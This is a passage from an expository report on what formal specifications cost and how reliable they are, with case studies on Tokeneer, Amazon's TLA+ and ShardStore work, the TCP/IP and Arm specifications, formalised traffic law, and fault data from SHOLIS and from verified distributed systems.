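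Tokeneer also shows that a ratio may have little to do with the specification. The core has 9,939 lines of code, 1,999 lines of proof contracts, which are conditions for the tools to check, and 6,036 lines that describe how data flows through the program. The ratio of contracts to code is 0.20 without the data-flow lines and 0.81 with them, and neither figure includes any of the Z text.

The number of known defects grew as more people examined the system. Barnes and colleagues reported none in the core software in 2006. After the NSA released the whole project publicly in 2008, other researchers studied it with newer tools, and AdaCore's *Tokeneer* page lists four defects. Barnes counted five by 2011, or one for every 2,000 lines of code. Two were harmless, but three could have weakened security. Barnes judged that newer versions of the tools would have caught one of the three, proving the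 remaining security properties would have caught another, and checking which code the tests had reached could have revealed the third. These remedies all involve checking the code, so they do not suggest that the Z specification was to blame.

The specification had a known weakness. The team wrote down six security properties, one of them only informally. The most important is that the door unlocks only when a person has a valid card and a matching fingerprint, when their card carries a valid authorisation from an earlier check, or when a guard overrides the lock. Cristiá and Rossi point out that the formula for this property compares the states before and after a step, but the intended property concerns whole sequences of states, which Z cannot express. The Praxis team noted this in the project's documents.

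Praxis had argued by hand that the specification satisfied its security properties. Cristiá and Rossi translated the specification into a language with an automatic prover, which proved 523 statements covering all the invariants and all but one of the security properties. They also proved several statements that together strengthen the case that the intended version of the main property holds.

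## What did Amazon's TLA+ specifications cost, and what do they cover?

Since 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have written formal specifications of designs. Unlike the teams behind seL4, CompCert, IronFleet and Tokeneer, they have not proved anything about the programs built from those designs. They began with TLA+, a language Leslie Lamport created for describing systems in which many things happen at once. They report spending weeks on this work, which seems hard to reconcile with the 20 person-years spent on seL4.

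### How a TLA+ specification works

A TLA+ specification describes a system by its variables and the steps that can change them. The core is usually a formula of the form

*Init* ∧ □[*Next*]ᵥ,

where □ means "always". A run of the system satisfies the formula if it starts in a state that *Init* allows, and if every later step either follows *Next* or leaves the variables *v* unchanged. *Next* includes the steps of the design and also those of its environment, such as crashes and lost messages. The author then states the properties that every run should have, and a model checker called TLC searches for a run that violates one.

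Suppose a data store must keep a record on two machines, A and B. The design has three steps: A saves the record when it arrives, A copies it to B, and the store confirms to the client once A has it. A fourth step comes from the environment, when a disk fails and its copy is lost. The property is that after the store confirms, at least one machine holds the record.

TLC tries every possible step from every state it reaches, and soon finds a violation in which A saves the record, the store confirms, and A's disk fails. The designer can make the store wait until both machines have the record. TLC then finds a run in which both disks fail. No two-machine design can keep the record in that case, so the designer adds the assumption that at most one disk fails, and the property holds.

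The design still has a fault. If A's disk fails after the copy to B but before the confirmation, no remaining step can complete the request, and the client waits forever. This doesn't violate the property, because the store never confirmed the request. To catch the fault, the author also has to state a liveness property, for example that every request eventually gets a confirmation.

TLC can search only a finite version of a system, with a fixed number of machines and records, so a search that finds no errors is strong evidence that larger versions are correct, but not proof. TLC also doesn't check the code that implements the design. When colleagues asked, the AWS engineers said they didn't know whether a program correctly implemented the checked design.

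### Six specifications and ten bugs

In *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), Newcombe, Rath and colleagues described using TLA+ on ten large systems and gave figures for six specifications. These six cover parts of S3, which stores customers' files; DynamoDB, a database; EBS, which provides virtual disks; and an internal lock manager, which stops programs from interfering with each other's work. Some are written in PlusCal, which is closer to an ordinary programming language and is automatically translated into TLA+.

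| System | Part specified | Lines, without comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | 3 bugs, some needing runs of 35 steps |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | 3 bugs |
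| Lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but a liveness bug missed |
| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | 1 bug, and an aggressive optimisation verified |

The six specifications total 3,031 lines, fewer than the 4,900 in seL4's abstract specification. They exposed ten bugs in the original designs. Longer specifications did not always expose more bugs, since the 102 lines for EBS exposed as many as the 939 lines for DynamoDB.

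Newcombe and colleagues didn't publish hours for each task, but they reported that engineers at every level from newcomer to principal learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some on evenings and weekends. Tim Rath, who had created DynamoDB's replication mechanisms, learned the language and wrote his specification in "a couple of weeks". Fan Zhang took about as long to write two versions of the specification for the S3 network algorithm.

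If Rath's specification already had its 939 lines after those two weeks, he wrote about 1,900 lines per person-month, compared with about 1,200 for seL4's abstract specification. Like the seL4 verifiers, he was describing a design that already existed, and he had also written detailed informal proofs of it. The two weeks don't include the time he spent thinking through those proofs, and they probably also exclude the time he spent running the checker and correcting the design. Rath still judged that TLA+ had taken less time than the informal proofs and was more reliable. An engineer at Dropbox needed longer to understand the protocol he was specifying than to learn TLA+, according to an email quoted in Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+*.

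### A data-loss bug 35 steps deep

Before Rath turned to TLA+, DynamoDB's replication had gone through design reviews, code reviews and long stress tests on real hardware. He had also tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. His informal proofs had exposed several bugs in early versions.

Rath ran TLC on ten machines with eight cores each and found nothing wrong with a small, complicated part of the algorithm. He then checked the broader fault-tolerant algorithm, and TLC found that the database could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps overlapped with other processing. The shortest run that exposed the bug had 35 high-level steps. That combination of events is unlikely on any one occasion, but AWS engineers had already seen others at least as complicated in their live systems. Rath was convinced that more reviewing and testing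 would not have found the bug.

A model is also useful for checking fixes. Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying an S3 algorithm with a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. Munteanu then added the fix that his team had already designed and reviewed. TLC showed that the same problem could still occur through a different sequence of steps, but a stronger fix passed.

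### What the specifications left out

TLC checks only the properties that somebody has written down. The engineers did not check liveness for the lock manager's lock-free data structure, so they missed a liveness bug.

Newcombe and colleagues also knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict certain slowdowns. If a server pauses briefly, its clients may time out and resend their requests. The added load slows the server further, and more clients retry. The system still makes progress, so it satisfies its liveness properties, but customers can't use it. TLA+ can express an upper limit on response time, but AWS's disks, operating systems and networks don't guarantee one, and a short delay isn't an error anyway.

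This has only partly changed. In *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, Brooker and Desai (2025) counted such failures among the main causes of unavailability in cloud systems. AWS engineers now study them with simulations, some of which reuse existing TLA+ models, but Brooker and Desai described the tools as early-stage and the modelling as expensive.

A specification doesn't help with parts of the system that it doesn't describe. In October 2025 a major AWS outage began with a race between automated updates to DynamoDB's DNS records, which tell clients where to find its servers. According to a 2022 Amazon paper, quoted by a participant in the mailing-list thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, the part of DynamoDB that had a TLA+ specification was the core replication protocol. The DNS race was outside that protocol, so checking the protocol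 could not have exposed it. Murat Demirbas, a distributed-systems researcher, wrote a TLA+ model of the race after the outage.

### Engineers who struggled with TLA+

The two-to-three-week figure comes from people who chose to learn TLA+ and succeeded. Brooker and Desai report that when AWS extended its use beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn the language and become productive with it. They attribute this to the language resembling mathematics rather than ordinary programming.

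Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, reported more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code repositories. The typical user they described is an engineer with a hard problem who learns the language alone in less than a week, writes a model, fixes the design and moves on. They called this use sporadic and asked whether the quick learning times reflected survival bias. Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, examined 16 industrial reports and found that the two main obstacles were the steep learning curve and the choice of how much detail to model. Published reports have a problem similar to survival bias because, as they warned, few companies write papers about failed attempts.

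AWS responded by adopting P, a language in which developers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is how many AWS programmers already think of their services. Microsoft had used P for the USB drivers in Windows 8, and AWS has developed it since 2019. The S3 team used it for a change, launched in December 2020, that guarantees a read returns the latest completed write. According to p-org's *Case Studies*, a page by P's developers, the team modelled all the core protocols involved. Brooker and Desai say the modelling removed several design bugs early, but they give no hours or line counts for the models.

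In p-org's *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*, the developers say that writing the specification can itself eliminate a large share of the bugs, before any tool runs. The seL4 team had a similar experience when its verifiers questioned the designers.

In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which checks whether the events a system logs, in testing or in production, match a behaviour that its P specification allows. Unlike model checking, PObserve checks the real program, but it covers only the runs that took place and the events that the program logged. Such links between specifications and code are rare. Only three of the 16 reports that Bögli and colleagues reviewed discussed an automatic way to keep a TLA+ model and its code consistent.

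### ShardStore

ShardStore is the program that stores data on the disks of S3's servers. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) described how they specified it and tested the code against the specification in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*. AWS noted on its storage blog that specifications are often large and complex, and that experts usually have to write them. The ShardStore team wanted specifications that its ordinary programmers could maintain, so it wrote them in Rust, the same language as the program.

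The specification consists of reference models, simple programs that accept the same requests as the real components. ShardStore's index, which records where each piece of data is stored, uses a complex structure spread across the disk, while its reference model is an in-memory hash table. A test generates a random sequence of operations, applies each one to both versions, and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. Other tests simulate crashes, and some run operations concurrently in many different orders.

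The reference models have 450 lines and the implementation has 44,048, a specification-to-code ratio of 0.01. The lowest ratio among the verified systems in Heiser's list is 0.22. But the tests that compare the models with the code have another 8,422 lines, and part of the specification is in those tests. For example, they include the rule that any data ShardStore reported as saved before a crash must be readable afterward.

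Two experts worked full-time on the models and tests for nine months, and a third joined for three months, about 21 person-months in total. They first wrote models in specialised languages, then switched to Rust when they considered who would maintain them. The ShardStore engineers, none of whom had experience with formal methods, later took over most of the work. By 2021 these engineers had written 18% of the code for the models and tests.

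The work stopped 16 faults from reaching production. Two were specification errors. One reference model did not update correctly after a crash, and another could reuse identifiers that other code assumed to be unique. Two faults in 450 lines of models is about 14 times the rate of the other 14 faults in 44,048 lines. The fault counts are too small for a reliable comparison, but the models contained mistakes even though they had been kept as simple as possible.

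The team accepted weaker guarantees than a proof would give. It left performance and availability to other methods, had no effective way to test crashes during simultaneous operations, and was still working on the code that interprets and routes requests. Random tests can also miss bugs in the code they cover. They missed one because every test used a cache so large that the program rarely needed data that wasn't in it. A person found that bug during code review.

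### Weeks at Amazon, years for seL4

Rath's two weeks are about one five-hundredth of the effort behind seL4's correctness proof. A closer comparison is the four months that the seL4 team spent drafting its abstract specification, which is about five times the length of Rath's and took eight times as long to write. Proofs and tools, rather than specification writing, therefore account for most of the difference between Rath's two weeks and the years spent on seL4.

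The table compares these two projects with ShardStore and with AuthV2, the AWS authorization program that engineers verified by proof.

| Project | What the specification describes | Connection to the code | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Design of replication and group membership | None | About 2 weeks to learn TLA+ and write the specification |
| ShardStore | Expected results of operations on its main components | Tests on the real code | About 21 person-months for models and tests |
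| AuthV2 | The decision on every authorization request | Proof, followed by testing | 4 years for the whole project |
| seL4 | Every operation a program can request from the kernel | Proof down to the C code | 4 person-months for the abstract specification, 20.5 person-years for the whole correctness proof |

Rath could choose which parts of DynamoDB to model and how much detail to include. Leaving things out is good practice in model checking because it keeps the search manageable. Demirbas (2026) advises modelling only the behaviour that matters. For Microsoft's Cosmos DB, this meant using a log of operations to describe what clients could observe, and omitting the database engine.

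Whoever writes such a model has to judge which details matter, and TLC doesn't flag a relevant detail that is missing. The seL4 team had less freedom, because its proof could not succeed until the specification included details such as the 34 implementation limits. A TLA+ specification can omit such limits indefinitely because nobody has to reconcile it with the code, which is part of the reason Amazon's specifications took little effort.

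Specifying a design takes less effort than verifying its implementation, and is enough for many purposes. Brooker (2024), who also worked on the first TLA+ projects at AWS, argues that verifying an implementation is not the only worthwhile goal. He says he has gained a great deal from using TLA+ and P to think through designs before building them. For AuthV2, which controls access to more than 200 AWS services, Amazon wanted a proof about the program itself. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that this took 11,570 lines of specification and proof for an implementation of 2,751 lines.

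## What does it cost to specify something that already exists?

The seL4 team could change the kernel when a proof needed it, and the kernel's designers could explain what they had intended. People who specify an existing internet protocol, processor family or traffic law have to describe it as it is. According to conference slides from Arm (2018), the processor company, a specification of such a system is useful only if it covers all the quirks of recent versions of the major implementations. The cost of writing one depends heavily on whether anyone can say which behaviour is right.

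### TCP/IP as three operating systems run it

TCP and UDP carry most internet traffic. TCP delivers a stream of bytes in order and resends whatever the network loses, while UDP sends single messages without guarantees. Programs use both through the sockets interface, a set of calls such as "connect" and "send". The official documents are in English, starting with an 85-page TCP standard from 1981 that many later documents amend. But a new implementation has to work with the machines already on the internet, even where they differ from the documents, so in practice the common implementations are the standard.

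In *Engineering with Logic*, Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues set out to write that standard down. They started around October 2000, published the specification in 2005 and revised their account of it in 2018. They chose FreeBSD 4.6, Linux 2.4.20 and Windows XP, which were current when they began. They wrote the first draft from the English documents, source code and some informal tests. They also recorded several thousand traces, which are logs of the calls and network messages on real machines, and built a program to check whether the specification allowed each one. When it did not allow a trace, they either corrected the specification or classed the behaviour as a bug in the implementation, and ran the check again.

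The specification consists of rules in higher-order logic, each stating that a machine in state *h* can move to state *h′* with an observable event such as a call or a message. Many rules have to leave choices open. When a program opens a socket, the operating system returns a number to identify it, and one simplified rule requires only that the number is not already in use. This rule is correct for Windows, although Unix systems typically return the next free number. Amazon's ShardStore team could compare its program with a reference model because each request had one right answer, but these rules can allow many, and some choices affect visible behaviour only many steps later. The checker therefore had to carry unknown values as constraints and backtrack when a guess failed.

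The project took about 11 person-years, much of it spent on tools and on finding good ways to write the rules. The total covers specification, tools and checking. The team did not try to prove any implementation correct, whereas code proofs account for most of seL4's 20.5 person-years.

The protocol specification fills 386 pages and has 25,800 lines, of which about 8,600 are mathematics and the rest are comments. The FreeBSD family's implementation has 15,000 to 20,000 lines of C, so the specification-to-code ratio is between 0.4 and 0.6, close to seL4's 0.56. However, the work took 11 person-years, which is only 65 lines of mathematics per person-month, compared with about 1,200 lines for seL4's abstract specification. Much of that gap is because the seL4 rate covers only drafting, while the TCP/IP total also includes tools, tests, corrections and a second, more abstract specification.

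The specification allowed 2,526 of 2,603 UDP traces (97%) and 1,004 of 1,095 TCP traces from FreeBSD (92%). The team traced none of the UDP failures to the specification. Of the 91 TCP failures, 43 came from 20 problems in the specification that the team had roughly diagnosed but had no staff to fix. The team also found 33 issues in the implementations and more than 260 places where the three systems differ. On FreeBSD, for instance, a program can tell a socket to wait for new connections whatever state the socket is in, and the machine may then send malformed messages. The specification allows this too, because the team treated the implementations as the standard.

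Traces can expose a specification that is too strict, but not one that is too permissive. A specification that allowed everything would accept every trace, much as the empty list satisfies the first condition in Heiser's sorting example. Bishop and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested judging permissiveness by whether the specification is strong enough to support proofs about programs or new implementations.

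They tested their second specification much less. It describes what two communicating programs observe and ignores the individual messages between their machines. Thirty tests exposed several mistakes. They had overlooked, for example, that sending a TCP message changes a timer, so the specification required some UDP messages to leave too early. They estimated that making this specification trustworthy would take about another person-year.

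Between 2015 and 2018 the project updated the protocol specification for FreeBSD 12. After minor changes, the specification passed 115 tests written by people outside the team, the first outside tests it had been checked against. The tests also exposed a gap in how it handled large amounts of data in transit. It still lacked selective acknowledgement, a newer feature of TCP, so the testers had to switch that feature off.

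### Arm's processor manuals

According to Reid's *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (2019), manufacturers made 21.3 billion chips with Arm-compatible processors in 2017. All are supposed to follow Arm's architecture, which defines what each instruction does and how the processor protects memory. Unlike TCP, the architecture has an owner, whose architects can settle disputed points.

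Arm's manuals already described most instructions in pseudocode, an informal notation for human readers. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to turn this material into an executable specification, but does not give the effort in person-years. The project covered two architectures, one for phones and tablets and one for microcontrollers, which together came to more than 6,000 pages, 1,570 instruction encodings and 50,000 lines of pseudocode. As with seL4 and CompCert, much of the thinking had been done before the project began. Reid later wrote that he would probably not have started without the pseudocode, which his colleague David Seal had created.

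Correcting syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines. Most were slips that would stop a tool but not confuse a reader. Filling the gaps was harder. In some places a comment stood in for the pseudocode, and writing the missing code revealed cases the comment had not covered. The basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving to the next was described only in English, in passages scattered through the manual, and Reid had to work out how it should treat branches, interrupts and memory faults. The registers that control the processor were the project's main unpleasant surprise, because some of their fields do not simply store the last value written.

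Reid then ran Arm's own test programs on the specification. The suite for the 64-bit architecture has more than 11,000 programs, which execute over 2.5 billion instructions. Just under half the tests cover debugging and multiprocessor features. Of the remaining tests, the specification passed every test of individual instructions and at least 98% in each category of system tests.

One failed test showed how hard it can be to find out what a specification should say. The English text and the pseudocode disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's simulator followed the English, and someone had changed the test to match the simulator. When Reid asked the architects, they said the pseudocode was right, and Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator. Going with the majority of these sources would have given the wrong answer.

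In 2017 Reid also checked the microcontroller specification with an automatic solver. He turned rules from the English part of the manual and properties suggested by the architects into 59 formal statements, and the solver looked for violations. *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* reports 12 bugs in a specification that "had already been very thoroughly tested". But in the longer account reprinted in his thesis, Reid says Arm had tested the version with security extensions heavily, had hardly tested the version without them, and had only partly tested the debugging features. Not all 12 bugs had escaped thorough testing, since the most serious one was in the version without security extensions, where the specification could treat a memory access as secure when none should be.

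The same work found nine issues in the English text. One rule describes what happens when a processor enters "lockup", a state in which it stops executing because it has hit an error that it cannot report. It makes five statements:

| Statement in the manual | What Reid found |
|---|---|
| The registers that record the fault are updated | Usable, as a requirement that at least one bit is set |
| The record of pending and active exceptions does not change | False, though true of the previous architecture |
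| The program counter is set to a particular address | True of the value a debugger sees, but a program sees a value four higher |
| A certain field becomes "unknown" | Untestable, because "unknown" allows any value, including the old one |
| Another field "is not set to 1" | Three possible readings: it must become 0, it may become 0, or it must not change |

Reid usually wrote down several readings of a sentence, tested which ones the formal specification satisfied, and asked the architects to confirm the reading that passed. This confirmation matters because the reading and the specification could both contain the same mistake. For the last statement in the table, the architects chose the third reading.

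Reid argued that the specification justified its considerable cost because many groups share it, including chip designers, test writers and people who verify software. Each group finds different mistakes, and the corrections reach all the others. Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues translated the phone and tablet specification into another language in *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (2019), and the result was complete enough to start an operating system. For its first 20 to 25 years, Arm documented processors after building them, but it now writes and tests the specification first.

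### Tax law and traffic rules

Someone who formalises a law usually can't ask the legislature what it meant, and courts decide only the disputes that reach them. Laws are still worth examining because they are the closest existing thing to a written objective for an AI system.

*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for legal texts. A lawyer and a programmer work as a pair on one document, in which each passage of law stands next to the code that expresses it. To test whether lawyers could read the result, the researchers recruited 18 graduate law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. The students read the code for Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home, and filled in a questionnaire. They then asked the researchers questions over video and filled it in again. The study tests whether lawyers can review a formal text with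 help, which takes much less work than writing one.

Traffic law has attracted more of this work because automated vehicles must obey rules written for human drivers. One of the larger efforts, described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), formalised 111 rules of the German traffic act that apply to motorway driving. It involved a carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems. The partners first examined the terms and rules from a legal standpoint and clarified them where they could. They then defined basic terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of", added a way to express time, and used these to write the rules. They programmed monitors for selected rules by hand and ran them on simulated traffic. These tests can show that a monitor flags what its formula forbids, but not that a court would read the rule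 the same way.

Even a simple rule can go wrong in translation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, gives the example that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. A hasty version in temporal logic, with □ for "always" as in TLA+ and ◇ for "eventually", would be

□(*red* → ◇*stopped*).

A car that drives through the red light and parks an hour later satisfies this formula, because it omits the condition "before the intersection". The stricter formula □(*red* → ¬*enter*) requires that the car never enter the intersection on red. This excludes the first car, but it also forbids a driver to obey a police officer who is waving traffic through. Somebody who knows the law has to supply each exception, and a reader can't tell from the formula alone that one is missing.

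Other rules contain terms that someone has to define exactly. The survey lists "keep a safe distance" among the German rules that researchers have formalised. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the one in front brakes fully. If both can brake equally hard, the car behind needs a gap of 30 metres with a reaction time of one second, but only 9 metres with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car only at 6 m/s², the gap has to be about 19 metres longer. The word "safe" does not specify any of these numbers, so whoever writes the formula has to choose them. Some temporal logics can also measure by how much a car keeps or breaks a rule, but only relative to the chosen threshold.

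Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, called traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They wrote that no earlier research had produced a consistent set of machine-readable rules for any one driving domain. Their set covers dual carriageways, and they evaluated it on a public dataset. Two rules may each be clear and still conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes representing each rule as a timed automaton (a diagram of states with clocks) and running several together to find possible conflicts. If two rules conflict, someone with legal authority still has to decide which takes priority.

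### "Specifications Don't Exist"

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, makes a general argument from difficulties like these. Galois is a contract research company of about 110 people that works on software security and reliability (Dodds, 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*). The article distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but the verified compiler CompCert shows how to do it. Nobody could start verifying a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser should do. The article argues that outside a few domains there is reason to believe that "no precise and coherent specification can be written".

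The exceptions are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which are also the best-known successes of formal verification. The article suggests that good specifications tend to be mathematically clean, easy to reason about, clearly bounded, agreed on by designers and users, and largely stable when the system changes. Most systems have grown piece by piece and lack these traits. When asked for a specification, clients have produced anything from two slides to a 7,000-page requirements document. When asked whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, they often had no view, because their work had never required one.

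The main example is PDF, which has been hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many working implementations. Users blame the reader program when a file won't open, so each reader tries to repair malformed files in its own way. In a large collection of PDFs, most are neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years formalising the format in SafeDocs, a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, working closely with the association that maintains the standard. The company says its final specification neither matches what real readers do nor defines what they should do.

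TCP is a good test of this argument because, like PDF, it has implementations that drifted apart after implementers were told to be tolerant in what they accept. An early internet standard gave them that advice, along with the advice to be strict in what they send. TCP also lacks most of the traits on Galois' list. Bishop and colleagues doubted that it has a simple essence, and they had to choose where to draw the boundary between the protocol and the operating system. They still produced a precise specification that allowed more than nine in ten of the recorded traces. The claim that no such document can be written is therefore too strong, at least when its writers can choose a few implementations and treat them as correct.

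The TCP/IP specification describes what three systems do, including behaviour that its writers considered mistaken. A team could describe three PDF readers in the same way, but the result would not tell a security engineer which malformed files a PDF reader ought to reject. Somebody has to decide that, and needs the authority to make others follow the decision. Arm's architects had that authority because other companies license the architecture from Arm. The PDF Association maintains a specification text but has not been able to make every PDF reader follow it.

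Bishop and colleagues had described the same difficulty years earlier and drawn a more hopeful conclusion. In their experience, people who formalise an existing system usually find that it is poorly defined and have to create a clear definition with the practitioners. Members of the group went on to do this for file systems, multiprocessors and parts of the C language. For C, they surveyed expert programmers, because practice differs from the written standard. Some existing standards were already precise enough to need less work. Bishop and colleagues cite the routing protocol RIP, whose English standard could support a proof without much addition. Its formal model was about one-fiftieth the size of the one for TCP.

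They also argued that specifying a protocol during its design would take much less effort, because the designers could make its hidden choices visible to a checker. They tried this on a protocol for an experimental optical network and reported "relatively low effort", but gave no figure. Galois doubts that the benefits of starting every system from a formal specification would justify the cost in most cases. There is little cost data to support either position. The optical network was a single research project, and Galois draws on its experience with clients and the PDF work.

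The two agree more closely on what to do with existing systems. Galois recommends partial specifications that are immediately useful, as test cases are. Bishop and colleagues wanted any specification that serves as a real standard to be usable for checking test results automatically, so that engineers benefit even if nobody attempts a proof.

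## How late are specification mistakes found?

The teams that specified TCP/IP and Arm's processors could look for mistakes by comparing their specifications with working systems. A team that specifies a new system has no working system to compare against until the code runs, so a mistake can go unnoticed through drafting, proof and testing, and sometimes through years of use. The longer it goes unnoticed, the more code, tests and proofs depend on it.

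Nobody can calculate what share of specification mistakes is found at each stage, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. The list of known defects in Tokeneer, for example, grew as more people examined the system. The available records do show what kinds of mistake were found at each stage, and for one project they also show how much effort it took to find them.

### SHOLIS

That project was SHOLIS, the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System, which advises crews on British naval ships whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with stored limits and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis, the company that later redeveloped Tokeneer's ID station, began writing the software for the UK Ministry of Defence in 1993.

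The requirements contained more than 4,000 statements in English. Praxis turned them into a specification of about 300 pages, in a mixture of Z and English, and engineers proved properties of the Z text early in the project. Later they also proved properties of the code. The whole project took 19 person-years. King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, counted 330 faults, meaning errors in the specification, design or code that could have reached the delivered system. Their earlier paper, *The Value of Verification* (1999), gives each phase's share of the faults and of the effort:

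| Phase | Faults found | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.5% | 5% |
| Proof about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% |
| Detailed design, code and informal tests | 26.5% | 17.5% |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% |
| Proof about the code | 5.5% | 4% |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Management, training and other work | 8% | 32% |

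The 1999 paper defined a fault slightly more broadly, but this hardly affects the figures. *Fault Breakdown*, a slide that appears to show the later figures, differs from the paper by less than one percentage point in every row.

Assuming 220 working days in a year, the proofs about the Z specification took about two days per fault found. System validation tests took about six days per fault, code proofs about ten, and unit tests about twenty. These figures cover the search for faults, including the time spent writing properties and tests.

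The Z proofs had an advantage because they came first, when the easy faults were still unfound. But King and colleagues reported a fairer comparison. Praxis's developers and an independent team within the company had both formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began. While two engineers worked on the proofs, the independent team went through the same document to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the engineers doing the proofs found 50 mistakes in the specification and the test writers found four.

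King and colleagues had not analysed how serious the faults were, and they considered 330 faults from one project too few to be conclusive. They also had no figures from years of use at sea, because the system was still awaiting evaluation.

### Contradictions, gaps and the wrong road

About 70% of the Z proofs involved preconditions. In Z, a single formula describes both when an operation is possible and what it does. The operation's precondition is true for the starting states and inputs that have at least one permitted result.

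The road under repair, used earlier to explain invariants, shows how this exposes a mistake. Its invariant was 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *N*, for *n* cars on a road that holds at most *N*. Suppose someone specifies "let a car enter" only as *n′* = *n* + 1, where *n′* is the number of cars afterwards. The result also has to satisfy the invariant, so the precondition is

∃ *n′* (*n′* = *n* + 1 ∧ 0 ≤ *n′* ≤ *N*),

which simplifies to *n* < *N*. If the author believed that a car could always enter, the proof fails when *n* = *N*, and the author discovers that the specification has no case for a full road.

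King and colleagues sorted 32 faults from the SHOLIS precondition proofs into types. Eleven were contradictions, mostly between the result an operation required and an invariant. In about four of these, the invariant was too strict and ruled out a legitimate situation. Seven faults were missing cases, like the full road. In another four, the specification didn't record that one thing had to happen before another, for instance that a user must make a selection before opening a certain page.

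In the other ten, the calculated precondition was correct, but six described the wrong behaviour and four did not specify what should happen to some variable, which in Z means that it may take any value. The engineers noticed these mistakes because they had to understand a formula exactly before they could prove anything about it. If the road in the example holds ten cars and the specification sets *N* to 12, every proof succeeds, and only somebody who knows the road can notice the mistake. A tool that found the proofs without anyone studying the formulas would probably have missed all ten mistakes.

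The 300 changes to seL4's abstract specification likewise came partly from failed proof steps and partly from discussion.

Other mistakes in the SHOLIS specification remained until the system validation tests, after the formal reviews, about 130 proofs and the writing of the program. These tests exercised the complete system and found about 70 faults. King and colleagues wrote that the faults "often originated from the requirements", or from capturing the requirements incorrectly in Z, while the code did what the Z text specified. They did not say exactly how many faults arose in these ways.

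Faults that the Z proofs exposed took little effort to fix, because usually only the specification had to change. King and colleagues expected the effort of a correction to rise rapidly with delay, but they published no repair times for the later faults. SHOLIS therefore provides good evidence about the effort of finding specification mistakes early, but much weaker evidence about the effort of fixing them late.

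### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for mistakes that remained in IronFleet and two other research prototypes, Verdi and Chapar, after the proofs were complete. Verdi, like IronFleet's IronRSL, keeps copies of a service on several machines. Chapar is a data store that guarantees that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

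The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and caused other faults that a real environment can produce. They also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An incorrect program could pass verification |
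| Unverified code connecting the verified part to its surroundings | 11 | Mostly crashes and hangs, also lost data and wrong answers |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report success wrongly, and one stopped the prover from running |

One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests in IronFleet. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server may receive "add one to the counter" twice but should act on it only once. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for duplicates by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to take the counter to any value.

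IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this. The system was meant to be linearizable, which roughly means that it behaves as if it handled requests one at a time. They did not take this to require handling each request only once, and they added a comment to the source code to make that clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because programs that use such a system generally expect the stronger guarantee. Whether the specification was wrong depends on whether it is judged by its developers' intent or by its users' expectations.

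The other specification bug was a simple mistake in an example program for Chapar. One client uploads a photo and then posts the message "Uploaded". A second client that sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check this, but it checked whether the message was empty instead. It ran this check only when the message said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail, even if the photo was missing.

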